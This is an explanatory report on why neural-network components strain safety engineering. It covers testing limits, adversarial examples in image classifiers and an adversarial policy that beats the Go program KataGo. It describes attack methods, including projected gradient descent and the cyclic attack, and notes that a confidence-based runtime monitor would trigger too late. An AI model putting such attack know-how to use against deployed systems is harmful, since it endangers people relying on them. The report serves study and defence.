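# Predictability and control of machine-learning components in safety-critical systems

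## Why learned components strain ordinary safety engineering

Safety-critical systems, such as aircraft flight controls, car brakes, radiation therapy machines and railway signals, can kill or seriously injure people when they fail. Traditionally, engineers wrote down how every part of such a system should behave, built the part to that description and checked the result. Manufacturers now also use learned components, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from fitting a large set of numbers to data. A learned component may find the pedestrians in a camera image or flag a suspected pneumonia on a chest X-ray. Engineers use learning for tasks like these because nobody has managed to write adequate rules for them. Because those rules are missing, the usual way of arguing that a part is safe suits learned components poorly.

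### The conventional safety argument

Conventional safety engineering has a very good record. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) uses airline-industry figures for 2022 to put the fatality risk on commercial jets at 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, someone who took one flight a day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

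To argue that a part is safe, engineers first list the hazards, which are states of the system in which an accident can happen, such as a delivery robot moving too fast near a pedestrian it has not detected. They estimate how often each hazard would lead to harm and how severe the harm would be, then compare the resulting risk with the level society will tolerate. They divide the required risk reductions among the subsystems, and many industries grade these reductions on a scale of safety integrity levels. A traffic light might need level 1, while an airliner's fly-by-wire controls need level 4, which requires the most redundancy and the strictest testing.

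Engineers next write requirements, for example that the robot's controller must cut motor power within a tenth of a second of a stop signal. Programmers write code to meet each requirement, reviewers trace each piece of code back to the requirement it meets, and testers check the requirements one by one. Finally, the manufacturer assembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is tolerable in the conditions the designers had in mind. The standards that give the details include IEC 61508 for programmable electronics in general, ISO 26262 for road vehicles, and DO-178C for aircraft software. For the most critical functions, the target is a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion), usually per flight hour in aviation.

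*Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning, lists several possible causes of the delivery robot's hazard, including a bug in the speed controller, a brake fault and a wrong prediction from the model that detects pedestrians. The conventional method works well for the first two, because a reviewer can compare the controller's code with its requirement and a brake supplier has data on wear. But a reviewer has no comparable requirement to check the pedestrian detector against.

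### What training produces

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. Millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine how much each intermediate result counts in the next step. To train a pedestrian detector, developers collect images and label each one with the right answer. A training program runs some of the images through the network and computes a loss, a number that grows with the network's errors. It then calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss, and adjusts them all slightly accordingly. After many rounds, the developers fix the parameters and measure the network's accuracy on labelled images they had kept out of training.

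In symbols, the program searches for parameters θ that make the average

(1/n) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

as small as possible. Here xᵢ is one of n training images, yᵢ is its label, f_θ(xᵢ) is the network's answer and L is the loss on that one image. Because the program minimises an average, a situation that appears in one image out of 100,000 has very little influence on the result. The network can reach a low loss and still get that situation wrong. The average also covers only the n images in the collection. Statisticians have proved bounds on how much worse a network can do on new inputs, but as the National Academies point out, those proofs depend on assumptions that practice violates.

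Training examples take the place of a specification. Developers convey their intentions to the component only through the images they choose and the labels they attach. If no image shows a person carrying a large cardboard box, nothing defines what the detector should do when it encounters such a person, and no blank entry in a requirements document alerts a reviewer to the gap. It is also hard to measure what a dataset covers. Almost every image is far from every other when compared pixel by pixel, and many projects reuse data gathered for a different purpose.

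Engineers also cannot read the logic of the finished component. They can print every parameter, but the numbers do not correspond to rules that a person could check. Researchers are working on ways to extract explanations from networks, but as of the end of 2024, the committee considered it impossible to find gaps and errors by inspecting a large network's internals.

Then there is the behaviour between tested points. An engineer who has loaded a steel beam with 10 tonnes and then with 20 can be confident about 15. To get similar confidence about a network f, one would want something like the robustness condition given in *Safety*:

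for all x and x′, if d(x, x′) < ε, then f(x) = f(x′)

Any two inputs closer together than some small distance ε should receive the same answer. No useful classifier meets this requirement everywhere, because its answer has to change somewhere, and inputs on either side of that boundary lie close together. In practice, nobody knows where all these boundaries are. In March 2018, an automated Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Academies, the perception system had switched back and forth between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object", which delayed the braking.

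Nobody can exhaustively test a large conventional program or a neural network, and a trained network is usually deterministic in the sense that the same input gives the same output. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) nevertheless contrasts networks with deterministic software because networks cannot be exhaustively tested and it is hard to reason about their correctness. Conventional programs also jump from one behaviour to another, at every "if" in the code. The difference is that a programmer wrote the "if", so a tester can find it and try a value on each side.

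### Predictability and control

Predictability is how well the people responsible for a component can tell in advance what it will do on new inputs. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, frame it as the question "what will an AI system do?", which covers correct and incorrect results alike. Predictability is therefore different from accuracy. A detector that always fails in fog, and only in fog, is predictable, so its owner can avoid using it in fog. A detector that makes fewer errors, but with no visible pattern, may be harder to use safely.

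*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study of military AI written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes predictability from understandability. A system is predictable if it does what people expect, and understandable if people can follow why it does so. The distinction also applies to cars and hospitals. An engineer may know from experience that a detector fails when the sun is low without knowing why. Learning that glare is the cause would help the engineer anticipate other possible failures, for example on wet roads, and test for them. Neither quality has an agreed scale. The study's recommendations, as summarised in *UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI*, include a common vocabulary and standard metrics for both.

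*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021) warns that autonomous systems will suffer failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". A developer may know roughly how often a component fails on a given kind of data and still be unable to name the next input on which it will fail. The failure rate may be enough for an insurer, but a safety engineer who has to design a safeguard against the failure needs to know more about its form.

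Engineers can narrow what they have to predict by stating an operating domain: the places, speeds, weather or patients the system is meant for. The National Academies equate this domain with the conditions that the training data cover. The two should match, but a manufacturer can easily declare a domain wider than its data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a component and the data it receives in use. Even a modest shift can matter. The National Academies describe a racing drone, trained by trial and error, that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. On a slightly altered course, human champions beat it easily.

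Good average performance can hide two kinds of error. The first is bias, which here means an error rate that is systematically higher for some groups or conditions than for others. The second comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered so that a learned component gets them wrong. Ordinary test data contain few such inputs because they rarely occur by chance, whereas an attacker searches for them.

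Controllability is how well the people responsible for a component can correct, bound or override what it does. They can correct it by collecting examples of a failure and retraining on them. The National Academies want systems in open environments to do this continually, with an "outer loop" that detects novel situations, gathers data on them and supplies it for retraining. A programmer can point to the line of code they repaired, but retraining can shift parameters throughout the network, which may then handle the old failure correctly and fail somewhere new.

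Engineers can also leave the component as it is and guard it at run time. *Safety* uses an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson of a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does, it may burst at a higher pressure and more violently. A relief valve lets the gas out before the pressure becomes dangerous, even if the walls are thin. Making a learned component more accurate is like thickening the walls. The valve might be a fixed speed limit outside the network, or a runtime monitor, which is a separate check that can hand control to a simpler, trusted fallback.

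The remaining means of control is human override, which depends on the operator's attention and trust in the system. Studies cited by the National Academies found that human monitoring breaks down as tasks become more complex and as one person supervises more robots. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), which deals with military systems, notes that operators have sometimes trusted automation blindly and at other times rejected its advice, depending on how designers presented the system and what feedback it gave. A brake pedal or an off switch therefore adds little control unless someone is likely to use it at the right moment.

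### How much testing can prove

Engineers cannot trace a learned component to a full specification or check its logic by reading it, so the safety argument has to rely much more on testing.

Suppose that each trial of a component fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that N trials in a row all pass is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

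(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N

If a component passes a thousand tests without a failure, the statistical rule of three supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that it fails no more than about three times in a thousand. The tests don't support a claim of a lower failure rate at that level of confidence.

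For a target of one failure in a billion hours, setting 3/N equal to 10⁻⁹ gives N = 3 billion failure-free hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so a single unit would have to run for about 340,000 years. A thousand units running continuously would need about 340 years, and one failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

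That is the best case, since it assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet with the human fatality rate would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, enough to observe about 96 deaths, before anyone could estimate its rate to within 20%. The same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive that far. Road testing can measure more common failures, such as minor crashes, much sooner than deaths. Reported injuries, for example, occur at 77 per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that a fleet matches that rate.

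On a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, criticized the choice of a hundred cars and called the resulting 400-year figure "just silly". Jones calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. On the same assumptions, they would cover 275 million miles in under six months. The arithmetic is right, and it weakens any claim that the evidence can never be gathered. But Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company could demonstrate before selling cars to the public, and a fleet of 100,000 is hard to imagine before then. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that it may be impossible to gauge safety accurately until a great many of the vehicles are on the roads.

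The limit on testing also predates learned components. In the exchange with Jones, Lorenzo Strigini of City St George's, University of London, recalled that he and Bev Littlewood had made a similar argument about aircraft software in 1993. They showed that the limited flying before certification adds almost nothing to the engineers' prior confidence in a 10⁻⁹ rate. With conventional software, that prior confidence comes from requirements, reviews and traced code, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that even this evidence could justify such an extreme claim. A learned component starts from a weaker position because it lacks much of that evidence.

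The calculation also assumes that trials are independent and randomly sampled, and learned systems tend to break these assumptions. A thousand trips along the same sunny road are close to one trip repeated. Every car in a fleet may run the same network with the same weakness, so one unfamiliar object could make them all fail. An attacker chooses inputs deliberately rather than at random.

Using test miles as evidence of safety also depends on the software staying the same. Developers improve learned components by retraining them, often to fix failures found in testing. Strictly, each new version starts with zero test miles. Some of the earlier evidence must still count in practice, but it is hard to justify how much when engineers cannot read the component's logic.

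Finally, the rule assumes that conditions stay the same, and distribution shift is a change in conditions. An engineer can infer little about driving in snow from a failure-free record in Arizona. Strigini, crediting the safety researcher Phil Koopman, agreed that such assumptions are "normally wrong". He still defended the calculation as a check on the best possible case, because evidence that is insufficient under constant conditions is certainly insufficient when they change. It therefore seems right to treat the 275 million miles as a minimum for an argument based on driving alone. Other evidence can reduce the number of miles needed. Engineers can simulate rare situations and, for some narrow properties, use formal verification, a mathematical proof that covers every input in a stated range.

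### Two engineering cultures

The National Academies released their study in October 2025, based on knowledge up to the end of 2024. It covers machine learning in physical systems, such as vehicles, medical robots and the power grid, but not chatbots. Its central finding is that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, which they must reconcile before the technology can reach its potential for performance and safety.

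The best vision model that the National Academies cite classifies 97.0% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They give 10⁻⁹ as a common baseline error rate for safety-critical systems. Compared directly, the model's error rate is 30 million times too high. The comparison is loose because the model's figure counts errors per photograph, while safety targets usually count dangerous failures per hour, and many misread photographs would harm nobody. The model also dates from 2019. But even a hundredfold improvement would leave the error rate 300,000 times too high, and the committee concludes that existing machine-learning methods cannot close the gap alone.

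The committee's answer is to design a system that meets the target even if the component does not, for example by adding radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) to a camera. If six detectors each missed 3% of pedestrians and their errors were independent, all six would miss the same pedestrian less than once in a billion times. Independence is hard to achieve, because darkness or heavy rain can degrade several sensors together. A car that braked whenever any one of the six raised an alarm would also brake many times when no pedestrian was there.

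Cultural differences between machine-learning researchers and safety engineers make it harder to design safe systems with learned components. Machine-learning researchers have concentrated on how well components perform in isolation, usually on shared benchmarks, and tend to favour general methods that work across many environments. Safety engineers begin with a particular system in a particular environment and ask how it could hurt someone. Their standards call for components to be interpretable and traceable, qualities that machine-learning researchers are still trying to achieve. The National Academies report "minimal interaction" between the two communities and say that, as a result, companies have deployed systems in public without ensuring the properties that would keep people safe. Many existing safety standards do not directly address machine learning, and a few forbid some of its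 applications.

The study calls for a new engineering discipline that draws on both fields, and for components with abilities that benchmark accuracy does not measure. A component should reliably estimate its own uncertainty on each input, so that the rest of the system can slow down or switch to another sensor when uncertainty is high. It should also detect inputs outside its competence, such as an X-ray showing a disease absent from its training data. But such a detector works only if the training data vary in all the ways that matter, and the National Academies acknowledge that nobody can check this before the system goes into use.

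## Image classifiers fooled by changes people cannot see

An image classifier is a network that takes a picture and gives a probability for each class in a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". More than a decade ago, researchers found they could change a classifier's answer by altering a picture so slightly that people would hardly notice. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a network classifies an elephant correctly but confidently labels it a clock after a subtle change to the picture. An engineer looking at the altered picture would see no sign of the error, and the same classifier may do very well in ordinary tests.

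### Definition and measurement

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Call this list of numbers x, its correct class c*, and the probability that the network gives to class c p(c | x). An adversarial example is a picture x + δ for which

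argmax_c p(c | x + δ) ≠ c*  and  ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The first condition means that the network's most probable class is wrong. The second means that none of the 3,072 numbers has changed by more than ε. For CIFAR-10, researchers usually set ε to 8/255, which is eight steps on the 0–255 scale that computers use for colour values.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which no such δ exists. It is a weaker requirement than the robustness condition in the previous section because it covers only the small neighbourhoods around the test images, not every possible input. Nobody can search a whole neighbourhood, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the images that the network still classifies correctly under all of them. A published figure is therefore an upper bound that a better attack may lower.

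Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. The usual attack, called projected gradient descent, leaves the parameters alone and changes the picture to increase the loss. The attack program calculates how the loss would respond to a change in each number in the picture, moves every number a small step in the direction that increases the loss, trims any change larger than ε, and repeats.

*RobustBench*, a public ranking of networks by robust accuracy from Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network that classifies 94.78% of test images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0.00%. An engineer can therefore predict that such a network will misclassify some altered version of practically any picture, and can compute that version, but cannot detect this problem from the ordinary test score.

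### Small changes that add up

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues offered an early explanation in 2015. They argued that networks behave almost linearly around any given picture, and that small changes to many inputs of a linear function can add up to a large change in its output.

Suppose a classifier multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds the results to get a score for "cat". A change δ then shifts the score by Σ wᵢδᵢ. Let there be 3,072 inputs with weights of size 0.05, some positive and some negative, and let each input change by 8/255. An attacker who knows the weights raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers the others, so that every term pushes the score the same way:

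3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255 ≈ 4.8

If the signs of the changes are random, most of the terms cancel. The typical size of the sum then grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

√3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255 ≈ 0.09

If the score is the logarithm of the odds, a shift of 4.8 can lower the probability of "cat" from 92% to 8%, while a shift of 0.09 lowers it only to 91%. Both changes have the same magnitude at every pixel, but the deliberately chosen one has about 55 times the effect of the random one. This explains why a classifier can tolerate random noise but fail under attack, and why testing with random noise is a poor way to find adversarial examples.

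Linearity has not held up well as a full explanation. If networks were linear near a picture, the best attack would be one large step in the right direction. In practice, attacks that take many small steps and recalculate the direction each time work better, which suggests that curvature matters. *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Lai, Dong and Jin, 2023) reviews two further difficulties. Tanay and Griffin pointed to linear classifiers that have no adversarial examples, so linearity cannot be sufficient. Moosavi and colleagues observed that training a network to resist attacks can make it more linear, although Goodfellow's account suggests the opposite. The arithmetic above still shows how thousands of tiny changes can have a large combined effect, but it does not explain why the trained weights make a network so sensitive to changes that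 mean nothing to people.

### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the answer in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, for example a measure of how furry the object is. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

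E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robust if the correlation survives the worst change an attacker may make:

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature helps to classify ordinary pictures, but an attacker can reverse it with a small change δ to the image. Ordinary training favors anything that lowers the average loss, so it favors a faint texture as much as a pair of ears if both predict the label equally well.

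To find out whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues chose a new class at random for each CIFAR-10 training picture and altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then changed the label to match, so a picture that any person would still see as a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained on these pictures correctly classified 63.3% of unaltered test photographs, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing.

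The adversarial changes were almost the only connection between the pictures and their new labels, so the newly trained network must have learned mostly from those changes. What it learned also worked on unaltered photographs, so the changes evidently contained real information about the classes.

Gabriel Goh objected that some visible, robust features might have leaked into the altered pictures along with the non-robust ones. To address this, Ilyas and colleagues ran a variant of the experiment in which they assigned every picture in a class to the same wrong class, for example all dogs to "cat", instead of choosing labels at random. A network that learned from the visible content of this set would call real dogs cats and score badly. The newly trained network still classified 43.7% of normal photographs correctly. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the scores were 87.9% with random labels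 and 64.4% with the systematic ones.

The same account explains why an attack computed for one network often works on another that was trained separately. Two networks trained on similar photographs are likely to pick up similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues compared five network designs and found that those that learned most from the mislabelled pictures were also fooled most often by attacks computed for the original network. A manufacturer that runs several different networks side by side for redundancy therefore can't assume that their errors under attack will be independent.

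The experiment shows that non-robust features are one source of adversarial examples, but it doesn't rule out others. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a fresh network could learn nothing useful, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that other causes may exist. Eric Wallace suggested that the fresh network in the experiment was partly copying the original network's behaviour, which it learned from that network's mistaken labels. Ilyas and colleagues replied that only non-robust features could have passed on that behaviour. According to Lai and colleagues, Li and colleagues later found that non-robust features do poorly when researchers train networks without labels or transfer them to new tasks. Non-robust features may therefore be shortcuts that work for one way of training, similar to the shortcuts that cause problems in medical imaging but harder to see.

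Researchers also disagree about how alien these features are. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suspected that many of them respond to small pieces of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. They trained networks on systematically mislabelled pictures and tested them on pictures rebuilt to contain only the features of a robust network. If the two kinds of feature had nothing in common, the networks should have scored no better than chance. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is 11%, the networks scored between 22% and 24%. On CIFAR-10 they scored only one to four points above chance. So there is some overlap, though the evidence is much stronger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

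### How much of picture space counts as a cat

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) start instead by asking how many of all possible pictures a network would confidently call a cat.

They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set

{x ∈ [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9}

where D is the number of values in a picture. The set includes every photograph, drawing or pattern of static to which the network gives more than 90% probability of being, say, a cat. To sample from it, Salvatore and colleagues begin with a picture of pure random noise. They adjust all its values in the direction that raises the probability of "cat", trim any value that falls outside the range from 0 to 1, and repeat until the probability passes 90%. Doing this many times from different noise pictures gives a large collection of samples.

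They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy. One measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances λⱼ of the samples along D perpendicular directions:

(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

The result is 10 if the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, and D if they vary equally in every direction. It was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, and about 10 for real photographs of a single class. A different estimate, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs.

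The gap is so large because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. A cube with sides of length 2 holds about a million unit cubes in 20 dimensions, but in 3,060 dimensions the number has more than 900 digits. Salvatore and colleagues therefore use the term "exponential misalignment" to mean that the network confidently calls vastly more pictures cats than a person would, and the sampled pictures look like static.

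The gap also appears with larger pictures. On ImageNet, where each picture has 150,528 values, an ordinary network's set had a dimension above 130,000, compared with about 20 for photographs. The researchers also tested CLIP, a model that matches pictures to written descriptions. When the description was a string of gibberish, the set had about the same dimension as for "a photo of a bedroom".

On this account, adversarial examples exist because the network's "cat" set fills so much of picture space that every picture of a dog or an aeroplane lies close to it. Salvatore and colleagues support this with a simplified model in which the set is an ellipsoid of dimension d and picture space has dimension D. As d rises, the average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid falls roughly as (D − d)/6, and in their simulation it dropped from about 500 to about 50. The model shows the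 direction of the effect but does not reach the scale of an actual attack, since changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 moves a picture a squared distance of only about 3.

The more direct test used 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to above 70%. If the account is right, more robust networks should have sets of lower dimension that lie further from a random picture. Salvatore and colleagues found both patterns, although nobody had trained the networks to reduce the dimension. For the most robust networks, the participation ratio fell to about 250, still some 25 times the figure for photographs. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, a few classes had ratios between 80 and 140, and some samples for these classes began as noise and became recognisable horses, dogs and deer. A network with 43% robust accuracy had much higher ratios and produced only static.

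This is a correlation across existing networks, and robust training could well lower the dimension and raise the robustness by separate routes. A stronger test would reduce the dimension directly and check whether robustness followed. The sampling method may also inflate the dimension measured for fragile networks. Each search starts from random noise, which has a participation ratio close to 3,072, and stops as soon as the network is 90% confident. If a fragile network needs only a tiny adjustment, its samples remain almost pure noise, and their measured dimension stays high for that reason alone. The nearest-neighbour estimate gives only a lower bound, because an accurate one would need far more samples than anyone can collect in so many dimensions. Still, it seems secure that ordinary networks give confident answers to noise after very small adjustments, and that robust networks do so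 less readily. Salvatore and colleagues say that the field has no consensus on why adversarial examples exist.

### Training against attacks

The main defence, adversarial training, is simple to describe. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss an attacker could cause:

min_θ (1/n) Σ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

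For each batch of pictures, the program attacks the current network to find a harmful δ for every picture. It then adjusts the parameters so that the network classifies the altered pictures correctly. The attack has to start over for every batch because the network keeps changing. With three attack steps per picture, training takes roughly four times as much computation as ordinary training.

Many other defences have failed. RobustBench, by Croce and colleagues, counts more than 3,000 papers on the subject and warns that it is often unclear which methods actually work. A common fault is that a defence hides the information an attack uses to find the direction in which to change an image, but leaves adversarial examples that a better attack can still find. Croce and colleagues therefore test every network with AutoAttack, a fixed group of strong attacks, and exclude defences that rely on randomness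 or on blocking the calculation of that direction. They also invite attacks designed for particular defences, and use the lowest robust accuracy found for each network.

Their tables give these figures for ordinary training and for the most robust network on each collection:

| Collection and permitted change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
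| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Most robust | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Most robust | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has improved slowly. The best 2019 network in the tables reached 59.53%, and the current leader, from 2024, still fails on about a quarter of these tiny images, either misclassifying them without any attack or being open to one. For ImageNet photographs, the share is about two-fifths. These failure rates are far higher than safety engineers allow for critical functions, and they cover only one narrow type of change.

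The robust networks in the table show almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, but they are larger than the ordinary networks. A fairer comparison is between two ImageNet networks of the same design, ResNet-50. Ordinary training gave an accuracy of 76.52%, while adversarial training gave 64.02%, with a robust accuracy of 34.96%. *VanillaBench* (2026), a benchmark of this loss, also reports that it is substantial between networks of matching design.

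Adversarial training can reduce accuracy in conditions that matter for driving. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained networks managed between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does improve accuracy on average across many kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. But a developer who uses it to block attackers could make a car's image classifier less accurate in fog, and would have to test for that separately.

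### Whether people are immune

People who look at the altered picture still see an elephant, but several experiments suggest that such errors may not be unique to machines. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, published in 2018, reported that people who saw pictures only briefly made more mistakes when the pictures carried adversarial changes. The study also used a control in which the same change was flipped before being added to the picture, which preserves the amount of noise but breaks its match with the picture.

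Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and made the changes smaller. In one experiment, participants saw two versions of the same photograph, for example an omelette. One was altered to push networks towards "cat", and the other to push them towards another class. Participants had to pick the more cat-like version. With changes of at most 2 steps out of 255, they chose the version altered towards "cat" on 52% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The effect was statistically reliable and grew with larger changes. A network not used to create the pictures chose the version altered towards "cat" 85.3% of the time.

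Earlier evidence of such agreement was open to doubt. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people could often guess how a machine would label strange pictures, including some that looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributed much of this to educated guesses based on colour and a short list of possible answers, and found that agreement fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for such factors. The omelette experiment is less open to that objection because the changes were subtle and participants' choices from the same pair shifted with the class they were asked about.

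So people and networks seem to share some sensitivity to faint patterns in photographs, which fits the finding that non-robust features carry real information. But the effect is weaker in people, and that difference matters for safety. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single altered pictures, people made few errors even with changes of 16 steps. The slight bias towards "cat" that people showed when forced to choose between pictures of omelettes would not make a driver misread a road.

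People may recognize images reliably even if individual parts of their visual system are easily disturbed. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) compares robust networks with recording sites in the visual cortex of primates. The study used image changes designed to disturb those sites. Fifty people judged whether pairs of pictures were identical, and at the smallest strength reported, they detected the changes with 51% accuracy, about the same as guessing. If individual sites are that sensitive, the brain must get its stability from how it combines them, or from something else that current classifiers lack.

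Adversarial training does not make networks classify images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four of the most robust ImageNet networks. They used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures, each of which two of the networks confidently labelled differently, for example as a lion and as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. On the pictures designed to separate it from another network, each network's label matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, no better than chance. A person's choice matched the majority choice of the other participants about 85% of the time, so the pictures were not simply ambiguous.

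These pictures were built to expose disagreement, so they are weak evidence of how often it would arise on a road. Reznik and colleagues therefore also tested 17 robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. On average, these networks' answers matched those of individual people 67.3% of the time, while people's answers matched one another's 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not match people more often than the rest. Adversarial training constrains a network's answers within a small distance of the training photographs, but beyond that distance an engineer still can't use human judgement to predict what the network will do.

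## A superhuman Go program that loses to a simple trick

Even the best image classifiers make mistakes on ordinary photographs, so their weakness under attack might fade as they improve. Programs that play the board game Go offer a way to check, because they have been far stronger than any human for years. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, so much of the skill is judging which groups can escape capture.

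### An opponent trained to beat one program

KataGo, a free program that David Wu released in 2019, combines a neural network with a conventional search. The network, which learned by playing against itself, takes a board position and gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search uses these numbers to explore likely continuations. Its limit is measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines before each move.

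Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. They froze a copy of KataGo and had a new network, with random parameters at first, play against it repeatedly. The new network learned only from its own side of each game. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An attacker must be able to run KataGo on any position to do this but does not need to see its parameters, so anyone with a copy of the program could try it. A random network would lose every game to the full KataGo and learn little, so the researchers began with an early, weak version and switched to stronger ones as the new network's win rate rose.

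The first attacker exploited a loophole in the scoring. It led KataGo to pass when the attacker would have more points if the game ended, and it won 99.9% of games against the network playing without search. Wang and colleagues then added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The same attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

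The researchers repeated the training against the patched version, and the new attacker found a different weakness, now known as the cyclic attack. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won all 1,048 games against the learned component alone. Against the whole program, with search, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Extra search therefore helps, but that much would take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer, which is too slow for most users.

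The attacking program beats KataGo, which beats professionals, yet it is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. Some theorists had argued that such rock-paper-scissors loops become rarer as players get stronger.

### How the attack works on the board

The attacker places a group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a large ring of connected stones. Meanwhile, the attacker places more stones around the outside of the ring. A human player would see the danger and could easily deal with it, but KataGo leaves the ring undefended for too long. The attacker then captures the whole ring, and KataGo usually can't recover from the loss.

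For most of such a game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and that estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. In a safety-critical system, engineers might want a runtime monitor to take over whenever the learned component reports low confidence, but in these games such a monitor would have acted too late to prevent the loss.

Wang and colleagues looked for the fault inside the network by comparing positions that contained a ring with positions in which changing one stone broke it. The network's internal values were similar up to its 25th layer but differed sharply in a few places in the 26th. This narrows down where the network processes rings differently, but does not explain why it misjudges them.

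One of the researchers, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, studied the attacker's games and learned to play the trick without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the trick against several other leading Go programs. The trained attacker itself did much worse against programs it had not practised on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. The trick was more widely useful than the program that discovered it because people could adapt it to new opponents.

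### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began adding positions from the cyclic attack to the training games as a defence. Human players have little trouble learning to counter the attack, so there was reason to hope that a superhuman program could learn too. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others. They trained new attackers against each defended program, usually starting from an older attacker's network.

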